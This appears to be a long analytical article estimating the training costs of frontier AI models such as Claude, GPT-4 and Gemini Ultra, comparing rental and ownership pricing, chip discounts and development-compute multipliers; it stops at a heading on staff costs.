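Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that outsiders had overestimated Claude's training compute. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan made the same point in a post that day and put most of that year's Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that set new records. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kaplan's post as saying that many models used "considerably less" and notes McCandlish's clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning.

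The 10²⁶ figure is a legal threshold and was not meant to describe a typical run. According to 机器之心, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use it to define which models face the strictest safety duties. Kaplan and McCandlish were arguing that compute has become a poor measure of a model's capabilities, and Anthropic wants legislators to lower the threshold to 10²⁵, so they had a reason to emphasize how little compute the models took. But McCandlish also acknowledged that publishing the information hurt Anthropic competitively, as IT之家 reported, and the company's direct knowledge makes the statement better evidence than an outside guess.

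An upper limit on compute isn't enough to estimate what a single model cost. Neither Kaplan nor McCandlish said which models fell below the limit, and an estimator would also need to know the chips, the number format and the utilization. On H100s at 40% utilization and an illustrative $2 an hour, a run at the limit would cost about $140 million. Most of the models would then have cost less than that, but how much less depends on their compute. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost $28 million, and one trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost $126 million.

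Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong user, pointed out in a reply to backslashN that the word "most" makes the statement consistent with Anthropic having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP for its largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5. The disclosure therefore doesn't contradict a high estimate for any of these models, whose training costs would attract the most attention.

Nesov's reply shows in unusual detail how an outsider revised an estimate. He had guessed that Anthropic pretrained its Claude Opus 4 models with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, using 8-bit numbers and computing power equal to about 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, he changed several assumptions at once. The table's compute totals follow from his parameter and token figures by the usual rule.

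| Assumption about Claude Opus 4 models | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in use for each token | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per such parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Pretraining compute | 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Equivalent number of H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |

The revised compute is about a quarter of the earlier guess, but the number of chips falls only by half because Nesov now assumes 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes at half the speed of 8-bit ones. For a run of the same length, the cost would also fall by half rather than by three quarters. Both columns are one person's guesses, and Anthropic has confirmed nothing about the second except that it is below the limit.

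How much an overestimate of compute changes the dollar figure depends on where the estimator started. An estimator who started from compute and assumed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a model that took less than 10²⁶ would get more than three times the actual cost, even with the right chips, format and utilization. At 40% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, the estimate would be about $420 million for a run that cost less than $140 million.

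A cost estimate based on the run's duration can be right even if the compute figure is wrong. Suppose an estimator knew that GPT-4's run took 57 million chip-hours but assumed 50% utilization instead of about 34%. The inferred compute would be 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about one and a half times the reported figure, but the error wouldn't affect the cost, which is calculated from the chip-hours. So the fact that outsiders overestimated Claude's compute doesn't mean they overestimated its cost, unless they calculated the cost from the compute.

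A developer whose final run is modest can still have a large computing budget. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That would pay for about 70 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at the illustrative $140 million each. According to 机器之心, Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments, generating artificial training data and reinforcement learning.

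## Renting or owning: two prices for the same chip-hour

If the leaked description of OpenAI's cluster is right, GPT-4's final run took about 57 million chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. At the hourly A100 prices that different sources use or report, those chip-hours cost between about $40 million and $285 million.

### Renting the chips

Patel and Wong arrived at $63 million by assuming that OpenAI paid about $1 per A100-hour in the cloud. They stated this condition and noted that someone else would have to buy the chips, the network and the data centre and rent them to OpenAI. The Decoder reported the $63 million without the condition. KDnuggets' *GPT-4 Details Have Been Leaked!* (2023) kept the $1 price but mistakenly gave $63 million as the cost of a single hour.

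The published inputs give slightly less than the published total of $63 million. At $1 an hour, 57 million chip-hours cost $57 million, and a run of 100 days, the longest that Patel and Wong mention, would cost $60 million. Reaching $63 million would take either a 105-day run or a price of about $1.10 an hour. Since they wrote "about $1", rounding may explain the difference.

Stanford HAI's $78 million estimate implies a higher price, about $1.37 per chip-hour. The AI Index does not give the hourly price, but Cottier and colleagues describe how they chose one. They collected 90 rental prices for various chips, providers and dates. They guessed each model's provider from its developer, looking for Google Cloud prices for Google's models and Microsoft Azure prices for OpenAI's, and then looked for a three-year rate from around the time of the training run.

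Cottier and colleagues applied a three-year rate to a run of about three months, as a stand-in for a negotiated discount. Based on quotes they had requested, they judged that this rate was closest to what a developer would be offered, even for a shorter rental.

Their rule for dating the run counts back from the model's publication. For GPT-4 it gives October 2022, although the run had probably started in May. The error should matter little, because the prices in their data were sparse and changed slowly.

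The actual price was probably Azure's. *The AI Brick Wall* (Patel, 2023) gave Azure's list price for an A100 on a three-year contract as $1.36 an hour. At that price, 57 million chip-hours cost $77.5 million, about 1% below Stanford HAI's figure.

Other customers paid more. Patel surveyed startups and larger companies and found a baseline of about $1.50 per chip-hour for clusters of 256 A100s. At that rate, GPT-4's training run would cost $86 million. Some companies had better deals, but few wanted to commit for three years to a chip released in 2020.

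On-demand prices, for customers who make no commitment, were higher still at the largest providers. *MosaicBERT* (2023), a paper on training a small language model cheaply, lists mid-2023 A100 prices from $1.10 an hour at Lambda to $5.00 at Google Cloud. The prices differ partly because some of the chips had twice as much memory as others. The trade site The Next Platform (2024) lists Azure's price for an eight-A100 server as $27.20 an hour on demand and $22.62 with a one-year commitment, or $3.40 and $2.83 per chip.

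At least one published estimate uses a price in this upper range. *On the workflow, opportunities and challenges of developing foundation model in geophysics* (2025) puts GPT-4's training cost at $224 million, assuming 25,000 A100s running for 95 days (the same 57 million chip-hours) at $3.93 per chip-hour. Its estimate is nearly three times Stanford HAI's purely because of the hourly price. The paper also puts Gemini's cost at $440 million for 136.8 million TPU-hours, or about $3.22 per TPU-hour. For the same number of hours, Stanford HAI's $191 million would be $1.40 per TPU-hour.

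| Price basis for an A100 | Per chip-hour | GPT-4's 57 million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership, with energy (Cottier and colleagues) | $0.69 | $40 million |
| Assumed cloud price (Patel and Wong) | $1.00 | $57 million |
| Lambda, mid-2023 (*MosaicBERT*) | $1.10 | $63 million |
| Azure, three-year contract (Patel) | $1.36 | $78 million |
| Survey baseline, January 2023 (Patel) | $1.50 | $86 million |
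| Azure, one-year contract, 2024 (The Next Platform) | $2.83 | $161 million |
| Azure, on demand, 2024 (The Next Platform) | $3.40 | $194 million |
| Price used for the $224 million estimate (*On the workflow, opportunities and challenges of developing foundation model in geophysics*) | $3.93 | $224 million |
| Google Cloud, 80 GB version, mid-2023 (*MosaicBERT*) | $5.00 | $285 million |

The high prices in the table are real, but a customer renting 25,000 chips for three months would be very unlikely to pay them. Press reports offer some evidence of what OpenAI paid. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic lose billions on AI development and operations* describes an analysis by The Information, which drew on internal financial data. The analysis put Microsoft's discounted rate for OpenAI at $1.30 per A100 per hour in 2024. At that rate, GPT-4's training run would have cost $74 million.

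Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI training and inference costs could reach $7bn for 2024* gives the same $1.30 but applies it to a server. A server usually holds eight A100s, so each chip would cost 16 cents an hour, about a quarter of the value an A100 lost each hour in 2022 by Cottier and colleagues' method. The $1.30 is much more plausible as a price per chip.

The reported rate is for 2024, and OpenAI may have had different terms in 2022. The rate may also differ from what an unrelated company would have paid. The Next Platform notes that Microsoft was investing billions in OpenAI and could expect most of the money back as payments for computing, so both companies had reasons to agree on an unusual price. Even so, the reported rate is within 5% of the one Stanford HAI's estimate implies.

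### Owning the chips

An owner pays for the hardware up front, so Cottier and colleagues begin with the purchase price and add the parts that turn loose chips into a cluster:

- An A100 cost $15,000 in 2020.
- Multiplying by 1.66 adds the chip's share of its server, for a total of $24,900. The factor is the price of Nvidia's eight-chip server divided by the price of eight separate chips.
- Multiplying by 1.23 adds the network between servers, for a total of about $30,600. This factor comes from an estimate that the network makes up 19% of a cluster's cost, since 1 ÷ 0.81 is about 1.23.

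At $30,600 each, 25,000 chips cost about $770 million, which is the published $800 million to one significant digit.

To work out how much of that value the run used up, Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses value because newer chips offer more computing per dollar. They take the rate from the historical trend in GPU price-performance, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so each year the value is divided by 10^0.14, or about 1.38, and the hardware keeps 72% of what it was worth a year earlier. The calculation has two steps:

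**starting value per chip = purchase cost per chip ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)**

**hardware cost of the run = starting value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10**

A year has 8,760 hours, so the bracket converts chip-hours to chip-years. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.303, and multiplying it by 0.14 gives 0.322, so at any moment the hardware is losing value at a rate of 32% a year. Over a full year it loses only 28%, because the rate applies to its remaining value, which keeps shrinking.

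For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues count depreciation from August 2020, allowing 90 days for delivery after Nvidia released the A100 that May. The training run probably began about 1.75 years later, in May 2022. By then, the value of a chip with its share of the server and network had fallen from $30,600 to about $17,400, and it was losing about $5,600 a year, or $0.64 an hour. Over 57 million chip-hours, that comes to about $36 million.

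The second formula is approximate because it holds the hourly loss constant throughout the run. The exact calculation, with the loss shrinking a little each day, gives $35 million. Cottier and colleagues accepted the small error so that they could work from chip-hours alone.

They estimate the energy bill by multiplying the chip-hours by the hardware's rated power, the share of that power it draws, the data centre's overhead for cooling and power distribution, and the price of electricity. They assume that GPUs draw 75% of their rated power and that a Microsoft data centre uses 10% more electricity than its computers do. If each A100's share of its server is rated at about 0.8 kilowatts and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, GPT-4's run used about 38 million kilowatt-hours, which cost $3 million. This brings the total to about $40 million, which matches the published figure.

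### How firm is the depreciation charge?

The method assigns no cost to GPT-4 for the first 1.75 years of the hardware's life, when the cluster's value fell from about $770 million to $436 million. That is fair if other work used the chips in those years, or if the owner bought them later at a lower price. The same 57 million chip-hours on new A100s at the 2020 price would have cost $64 million before energy.

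When Cottier and colleagues lowered the depreciation rate to 0.10 orders of magnitude a year, their estimates fell by 15% on average, and raising it to 0.18 increased them by 10%. The effect is modest because, at a higher rate, the hardware loses a larger share of its value during the run but is already worth less when the run starts.

Market prices raise a more serious doubt about the hardware cost. In the same paper, Cottier and colleagues list a sale price of $12,500 for an A100 in 2022, 17% less than in 2020, but their formula values the chip at only about $8,500 at the start of GPT-4's run. If the A100 was still worth $12,500 at that point and then lost value at the assumed rate, the hardware cost of the run was about $54 million. If it instead kept losing value as slowly as it had since 2020, the cost was about $15 million. Two sale prices are weak evidence for either figure, but they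 suggest that the hardware cost is much less certain than the tests of the depreciation rate imply.

A simpler approach is to spread the purchase price evenly over the hardware's useful life. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a paper on training models with a university's resources, assumes five years. With a five-year life, the hardware cost of GPT-4 would be $40 million before energy, only slightly more than the depreciation formula gives, and with a six-year life it would be $33 million. Both figures hold only if the owner uses the chips every hour of every year.

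The choice of lifetime can even make owning look more expensive than renting. The Next Platform estimated that owning a server with eight H100s costs about $46 an hour, when Amazon charged $43.16 an hour to rent one on a three-year contract. The site priced 3,000 such servers at $1.2 billion, or $400,000 each. Dividing $400,000 by $46 gives about 8,700 hours, so the site had spread the whole price over one year. Over five years, the same server would cost about $9 an hour.

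### Why rent is about twice as high

Cottier and colleagues' rental estimates are about twice their ownership estimates on average, and the ratio for GPT-4 is typical. The $38 million difference for GPT-4, or about 67 cents per chip-hour, has to cover costs that the ownership estimate omits, including the data centre building, its staff and maintenance, and interest on any loan to buy the hardware. SemiAnalysis' *AI Cloud TCO Model*, a spreadsheet model of a cloud provider's finances, also has entries for repairs, sales and marketing, and tax.

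The return on capital is probably one of the larger parts of the gap. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that providers renting out large clusters for four or five years typically earn a yearly return in the teens on the project. GPT-4's cluster was worth about $436 million when the run began. At an illustrative 15% a year, the owner would want a return of $17 million over 95 days, which is nearly half of the gap.

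Providers also have to recover the cost of hours when nobody rents their chips. If customers use a chip 80% of the time, each rented hour has to cover an hour and a quarter of ownership, so the 64 cents of lost value becomes 80 cents. On-demand customers can leave at any time, so providers have to charge them enough to cover the gaps. A customer who signs for several years takes on the risk that the chips will sit idle and that they will be worth less by the end of the contract. This helps explain why Azure's three-year price was less than half of its on-demand price.

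Rents depend on demand as well as on the provider's costs. SemiAnalysis found that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers were renewing contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. If rents had fallen at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, they would have dropped by roughly half to three-fifths over those two or three years.

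In such a market, the two methods' estimates can diverge. Chips that hold their value depreciate little, which should lower the ownership estimate, but their owner could also rent them out at a high price. An estimator who applies the usual depreciation rate to chips used to train a model in 2026 may therefore overstate their loss of value while greatly understating what the chip time was worth.

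### Which price to use

Cottier and colleagues recommend the ownership method for leading models when the data allow it. They argue that large developers usually own their hardware or have private rental agreements, so they pay less than public rental prices, and that the method separates spending on chips, servers, networking and energy. Rental prices are easier to find and are useful when a chip's purchase price is unknown. The two methods give similar growth rates, with the cost of training leading models growing by a factor of 2.4 a year under the ownership method and 2.5 under the rental method.

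The recommendation is less convincing for estimating how much GPT-4 cost, because OpenAI rented the chips from Microsoft. The $40 million figure estimates what the run cost Microsoft, which owned them, in depreciation and electricity. The rental estimate of $78 million is a better guide to what OpenAI paid, especially as the reported rate of $1.30 an hour gives nearly the same total. Epoch AI itself later used rental prices of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour for GPT-4.5 in *OpenAI compute spend*, although it thought the model had been trained at a Microsoft site in Arizona.

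Google owns its chips, so the ownership method is better for estimating what it spent on training Gemini Ultra. But Google also rents TPUs to customers. If it could have rented out the chips that trained Gemini Ultra, the run cost Google the rental income it gave up. The rental price, minus the expense of finding and serving customers, is a reasonable measure of that income. Google gave up no income if the chips would otherwise have stood idle.

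The purchase price of $800 million matters to a company deciding whether it can compete. A newcomer may not find a provider willing to rent out 25,000 chips for only 95 days, and if it buys them it must pay the full price. Yafah Edelman makes a similar argument in *Report on Frontier Model Training*. Edelman accepts that renting the hardware for GPT-4's final run would cost only about $60 million if the developer committed to a much longer rental, but thinks that about $500 million better reflects the investment needed to produce such a model. Edelman checked this figure with a rough estimate of the hardware's price, which also came to $500 million. For 25,000 chips that is $20,000 each, about a third less than Cottier and colleagues assumed.

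Purchase prices can't be added up across models. Over five years, one cluster could complete 19 runs as long as GPT-4's, and charging the full $800 million to each run would count the same hardware 19 times.

### Repeating the run on newer chips

Patel and Wong also estimated the cost of training GPT-4 again with the hardware available in July 2023. They calculated that about 8,192 H100s could do it in 55 days, for $21.5 million at $2 per chip-hour. This is about a third of their $63 million estimate for the original run. The lower figure is useful to a company that wants to train a model of the same size, but it is not an estimate of what OpenAI spent in 2022, when the H100 was not yet available.

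The number of chip-hours falls from 57 million to 10.8 million, a factor of 5.3, while the assumed price per hour doubles. The H100's peak speed in 16-bit formats is only 3.2 times the A100's, so the faster chip accounts for only part of the reduction. To finish in 55 days, the H100s would have to reach about 56% of that peak, compared with 32% to 36% in the original run. Patel and Wong blamed the original run's low utilization partly on frequent failures and slow connections between parts of OpenAI's cluster, and a second attempt might avoid these problems. The new run could also use 8-bit numbers for some of the work. At 35% utilization in a 16-bit format, the new run would take about 17 million chip-hours and cost $35 million.

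The Next Platform's estimate for the same task is $124.5 million. The site based it on a March 2024 talk in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that training a model like GPT-4 on H100s took 90 days. The site assumed 8,000 chips, which makes 17.3 million chip-hours, and used what it believed was Amazon's one-year price, about $7.20 per chip-hour. Its estimate is 5.8 times Patel and Wong's because it has 1.6 times as many chip-hours and 3.6 times the hourly price.

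The Next Platform also said that finishing in 30 days instead of 90 would cost $351.8 million. That is the price of renting three times as many servers for the full 90 days. Renting them for only 30 days would use the same number of chip-hours as the original 90-day run and, at the same hourly price, cost the same. The site concluded that a customer who trained the model four times in the cloud might as well buy the hardware, but at the corrected cost it would take about ten runs to reach the $1.2 billion purchase price.

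The cost of repeating the training run also depends on when the customer rents. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes past H100 rental prices, which can be multiplied by Patel and Wong's 10.8 million chip-hours. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) adds two prices for October 2026, one from transactions and one from advertisements.

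| Date and type of price | H100 price per hour | Cost of repeating GPT-4's run |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023, assumed by Patel and Wong | $2.00 | $22 million |
| Second half of 2023, one-year contract | $2.65–3.30 | $29–36 million |
| October 2025, one-year contract | $1.45–1.95 | $16–21 million |
| March 2026, one-year contract | $2.00–2.70 | $22–29 million |
| October 2026, transactions | $2.74 | $30 million |
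| October 2026, advertised | $3.53 | $38 million |

Patel and Wong's $2 was below the usual one-year price when they wrote, so their estimate was probably low for most customers. The cost of repeating the computation then fell for two years and rose again during the shortage of 2026. By October 2026, repeating it on the same type of chip cost nearly twice as much as at the lowest prices a year earlier.

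Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs of GPT-4's size in a month, or about 70 in the time the original run took.

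## What the developer paid for its chips: Nvidia discounts and Google's TPUs

An hour on one of Gemini Ultra's TPU v4 chips cost almost the same as an hour on one of GPT-4's A100s by the rental method, about $1.40 against $1.37. The TPU cost about 22 cents an hour by the ownership method, and the A100 about 69 cents. This is why Gemini Ultra's rental estimate is 6.4 times its ownership estimate, while GPT-4's is about twice its ownership estimate. The TPU v4 is nearly as fast as the A100, so most of the difference comes from what Google paid for its chips. That cost is an estimate, because Google did not sell TPUs at the time.

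### Two substitutes for a TPU price

Cottier and colleagues calculated one value that was probably too low and another that was probably too high, then chose a figure between them.

The low value is an estimate of what a TPU v4 cost to manufacture. It starts from the parts of Nvidia's H100, which cost about $8,665 per chip including the chip's share of the server:

- A TPU v4 has 28% of the H100's speed, and 28% of $8,665 is about $2,400.
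- The TPU v4 came out more than a year before the H100, when the same computing power cost more to produce. Multiplying by 1.48 to allow for this gives about $3,600.
- Dividing by about 1.6 removes the server and leaves about $2,200 for the chip.

This leaves out the cost of designing the chip, the higher fixed cost per chip from TPUs' smaller production runs, and the share that goes to Broadcom, which develops TPUs with Google.

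Cottier and colleagues based the high value on what a GPU of equal performance would have sold for. Their two A100 prices, $15,000 and $12,500, average $13,750. A TPU v4 has about 88% of the A100's speed, so the high value is $12,100. This price includes Nvidia's profit margin, which Google does not pay on its own chips.

The geometric mean of the two values (the square root of their product) is about $5,200. It is 2.3 times the low value and the high value is 2.3 times the mean, so it suits an estimator who thinks an error by a given factor is equally likely in either direction. The ordinary average is about $7,200.

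The same method puts the cost of every TPU from the first generation to the fourth between $5,000 and $5,500. The chips became faster at about the same rate as computing became cheaper, so the two adjustments nearly cancelled out. The steady estimate is therefore largely a product of the method and doesn't show that Google paid the same price for all four generations.

The table shows Gemini Ultra's ownership estimate recalculated for each chip cost. Electricity stays at $2.7 million, or 9% of the published figure, and server and networking costs rise and fall with the chip cost, as in the original method.

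| Assumed cost of a TPU v4 | Basis | Gemini Ultra, ownership | Rental estimate ÷ ownership estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,200 | Manufacturing cost | $14 million | 13 |
| $5,200 | Geometric mean | $30 million | 6.4 |
| $7,200 | Ordinary average | $40 million | 4.7 |
| $12,100 | Price of an equally fast GPU | $67 million | 2.9 |

Uncertainty about this one input changes the estimate by a factor of nearly five. Even at the highest chip cost, Gemini Ultra's rental estimate is 2.9 times its ownership estimate. That ratio is still higher than GPT-4's, partly because the ownership method treats the TPUs as slightly older than GPT-4's A100s, so they lose more of their value before training begins. Google Cloud's rental price does not reflect this loss of value.

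The TPU estimates also affect the long-term trend in training costs. Of the 41 leading models for which Cottier and colleagues calculated ownership costs, 19 were trained on TPUs. Excluding those models raises the estimated growth rate from 2.4 times a year to about three times a year.

### What Google paid Broadcom

Google designs the overall architecture of a TPU, and Broadcom turns it into a physical design, orders the chips from the manufacturer TSMC and sells them to Google. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of chip sales now estimates the TPU's price more directly, by adding Broadcom's profit to the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and other parts.

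The parts for a TPU v4 cost between $1,100 and $1,500, well below the $2,200 that Cottier and colleagues had estimated by scaling from the H100. If Broadcom keeps 62% of the selling price as gross profit, a chip that costs $1,300 to make sells for about $3,400, which is Epoch AI's median estimate of what Google paid. The estimate's range is $2,700 to $4,500.

Broadcom does not publish its margin on TPUs, so Epoch AI's researchers inferred it from executives' remarks to investors and from analysts' estimates. In January 2026 they lowered their assumed margin for 2023 from 65–75% to 55–70% after hearing from experts, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. At the midpoints of these ranges, the estimated price of a chip that costs $1,300 to make falls from about $4,300 to $3,500.

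At $3,400 per TPU, Gemini Ultra's ownership estimate falls from $30 million to about $21 million if server and networking costs drop in proportion, or to about $25 million if they stay the same. Neither figure includes the salaries of Google's own chip designers, because Google doesn't pay those through Broadcom.

The ownership estimate also depends on when Google bought the chips. Cottier and colleagues count depreciation from the announcement of the TPU v4 in 2021, so by their method the chips had lost almost half their value when training began in 2023. But Epoch AI dates the main production of the TPU v4 to roughly November 2022 through April 2023. If Google paid $3,400 per chip during those months and began training in the middle of 2023, the chips had lost only about 15% of their value, and the ownership estimate is about $32 million.

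On those assumptions, the chips were cheaper than Cottier and colleagues thought but also newer, and the two corrections almost cancel. So the published estimate of $30 million could be about right even if its chip price and depreciation are both wrong. However, Epoch AI's model starts in 2022, so it can't show how many TPU v4s Google had bought before then.

### Discounts on Nvidia chips

Nvidia sells its chips, so estimators can at least find a price, but a large customer may not have paid that price. When Nvidia released the A100 in 2020, it listed its own eight-chip server at $199,000, or about $25,000 per chip. A company that buys thousands of servers can negotiate a bulk discount or choose a cheaper server.

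Nvidia sells a complete server, the DGX. It also sells the main GPU components as the HGX, which companies such as Dell and Supermicro build into their own servers. Cottier and colleagues thought HGX servers better suited to large custom clusters but found very little information on their prices, so they used DGX prices, which probably overstate the cost for many large buyers. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that Nvidia's complete H100 servers brought in only about a fifth of its data centre revenue.

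The type of server affects the cost estimate. In one breakdown of an HGX server with eight H100s, the whole server costs 38% more than the GPUs alone. For the A100, Cottier and colleagues added 66% to the GPU price. Using 38% instead would lower GPT-4's hardware cost by 17% and the ownership estimate from $40 million to about $34 million.

A 30% discount on the whole cluster would lower the $40 million estimate for GPT-4 by about $11 million, to $29 million. About $36 million of the estimate is hardware, and the rest is electricity, which the discount would not change. The price of buying the cluster would fall from $800 million to $560 million. If Nvidia took 30% off only the GPUs, which make up about half the cost of the hardware, the estimate would fall less, to about $35 million.

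Prices for the H100 suggest that a 30% discount is realistic. In public listings that Epoch AI collected, H100 servers generally cost about $35,000 per GPU. By 2025, SemiAnalysis put the price for the largest cloud companies at $190,000 for a server with eight GPUs, or just under $24,000 per GPU, which is 32% below the public listings. The gap may reflect both harder bargaining and cheaper server designs, so an estimator who applied the full discount and then also assumed a cheaper server could count the same saving twice.

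Nvidia's sales figures also suggest that buyers paid well below the listed prices. Jensen Huang said the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation outside China for $100 billion, an average of $25,000 per chip. Both numbers are round, and both include the H200, an improved version with more memory.

None of this shows what Microsoft paid for the A100s that trained GPT-4. Reports from 2023 put the price of an A100 at about $10,000, a third less than the price Cottier and colleagues used for 2020. But by 2023 the A100 was three years old and Nvidia was selling its successor. The ownership method already subtracts depreciation, so treating the whole drop as a bulk discount would count some of that depreciation twice.

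Some discounts do not appear in a chip's price. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, estimate that OpenAI saved about 30% on its whole fleet of Nvidia chips without installing any TPUs, because it could threaten to switch to them. They think Nvidia prefers investing in its largest customers to cutting prices, because lower profit margins would alarm its shareholders. Even an estimator with Nvidia's invoices to these customers would therefore overstate what the chips cost them. The 30% estimate is for 2025, so it is not evidence that OpenAI made a similar saving when it trained GPT-4 in 2022.

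### Whether GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra cost more

Gemini Ultra cost far more to train than GPT-4 according to the rental estimates ($191 million against $78 million), but less according to the ownership estimates ($30 million against $40 million). The order changed because Cottier and colleagues replaced the rental price of a TPU with an estimate of its cost to Google, not because they had found an error in the rental figures.

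The ranking based on rental cost is the more reliable of the two, because its order would change only if Gemini Ultra's assumed chip-hours were more than twice the true number.

A much smaller error would overturn the ownership ranking. Gemini Ultra would cost as much as GPT-4 if a TPU v4 cost Google about $7,100, which is 37% more than the estimate but far below the high value of $12,100. Using the ordinary average of the low and high values would be enough to produce a tie. A 30% discount for Microsoft would also produce one, by lowering GPT-4's cost to $29 million.

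Errors could also widen the gap between the two models' estimated costs. If Google paid $3,400 for a TPU, with depreciation still counted from 2021, Gemini Ultra would cost about half as much as GPT-4. The evidence on chip prices is too weak to say confidently which run used up more hardware value.

The gap widens when the method matches how each company got its chips. GPT-4 cost $78 million by the rental method, and Gemini Ultra cost $30 million by the ownership method. But the $30 million leaves out the buildings and staff that OpenAI's rent helped to pay for. The comparison suggests that Google had cheaper access to computing, not that Gemini Ultra took less computing to train.

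### TPUs on the market

Outsiders now have better evidence of what TPUs cost because Google has begun supplying them to other companies' data centres. In November 2025, Patel and colleagues reported that Anthropic would get access to a million TPU v7s, which are two generations newer than the v5 family. Anthropic would buy 400,000 of them from Broadcom in finished racks for about $10 billion and rent the other 600,000 from Google Cloud.

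The purchase works out at $25,000 per chip, including its share of the rack. This price provides a rough check on the allowances for servers and networking that Cottier and colleagues borrowed from Nvidia's products, which together double the price of a chip. Epoch AI's median estimate of what Google pays for a TPU v7 is $12,000, and doubling that gives $24,000. The close match is some support for applying the allowances to TPUs, but Anthropic's price may include profit that Google would not pay, and one research firm put the chip at only $8,000.

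*Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports from an investor call that Alphabet, Google's parent company, first delivered TPUs to customers' data centres in the second quarter of 2026. Alphabet did not disclose the customers or the terms. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that by October the company was calling these sales "a meaningful contributor" to its cloud division's growth. Thomas Kurian, who heads Google Cloud, stressed that customers buy a complete system with networking and software, so even a published sale price would cover more than the chips.

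For the TPUs that Anthropic rents, Patel and colleagues estimate a price of $1.60 per chip-hour and a total contract value of $42 billion. At that price, $42 billion would pay for all 600,000 chips around the clock for five years. Patel and colleagues consider the rate low compared with others they have heard, and think Google would give such a large customer favourable terms.

*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) puts Google's own cost for the same chip at about $1.03 an hour. This is a total cost of ownership, which covers more than depreciation and electricity. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* explains that an outside customer's cost is higher because it includes the seller's profit. Anthropic's estimated rent is about 1.6 times Google's cost.

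The method that Cottier and colleagues used for Gemini Ultra gives a similar result for a new TPU v7. At $24,000 per chip, including its server and network, the hardware loses about 88 cents of value an hour, and renting it costs 1.8 times that. Both ratios are close to GPT-4's ratio of two and far below Gemini Ultra's 6.4, so renting a TPU does not always look six times as expensive as owning one. Gemini Ultra's ratio is so high because it compares a public rental price with the remaining value of chips that the estimators treated as cheap and two years old.

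Other developers now train models on Google's chips too. Patel and colleagues report that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 on several types of hardware, including TPUs. Anthropic also uses Amazon's Trainium2 chip. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that each Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000. An H100 has about one and a half times the Trainium2's rated speed but sells for more than $20,000. To estimate the cost of such a model, an outsider would need to know how many hours Anthropic used each type of chip, how many of each it used, and whether it owned or rented them.

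## Which activities the figure covers: final run, experiments and staff

An estimate that covers only the final training run leaves out what OpenAI and Google spent on computing before and after that run, and on the people who designed the models. Including these expenses raises GPT-4's estimated cost from $40 million to between about $125 million and $175 million, assuming the same chip prices.

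### Computing outside the final run

Developers pay for experiments and failed runs before the final run, and for fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and evaluation after it. Cottier and colleagues cover all of this with one multiplier, the computing for a model's whole development divided by the computing for its final run. Their 90% interval for the multiplier is 1.2 to 4, which puts the cost of GPT-4's development computing between $48 million and $160 million.

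The median, 2.2, is the geometric mean of the range's two ends. Applying it to GPT-4 gives $88 million, close to the $90 million reported for hardware over the model's whole development. The reported figure for GPT-3 is $4 million.

The range rests on four pieces of evidence:

| Case | Evidence | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Smaller versions took 14% as much computing as the full model | At least 1.14 |
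| BLOOM | Smaller models took about 63% of the project's computing | 2.7 |
| OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3 | Developers put the total cost at "roughly 2x" the largest run | About 2 |
| Meta's AI infrastructure | One part experiments to two parts training | At least 1.5 |

The GPT-3 value is a minimum because it leaves out failed runs and any experiments that OpenAI did not publish. Meta's ratio is also a minimum because its "training" category includes retraining and tuning settings. The ratio covers all of Meta's AI work, so it may not apply to a large language model.

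The other two cases are closer to what an estimator needs, but neither resembles GPT-4 much. The OPT-175B team was copying a known design, so it had less to find out. The BLOOM project released its smaller models for others to use, so part of that 63% went to finished models. Cottier and colleagues had no direct evidence from GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra. They chose 4 as the upper end because a developer could plausibly need several large experiments before the final run.

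The multiplier also compares amounts of computing rather than cost, and experiments may cost more per operation. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) point out that research work tends to keep chips less busy because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If GPT-4's experiments and other work took 1.2 times as much computing as the final run, as the median implies, but at half the utilization, they would take 2.4 times as many chip-hours. The total would then be 3.4 times the cost of the final run, or $136 million instead of $88 million.

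### The cost of staff

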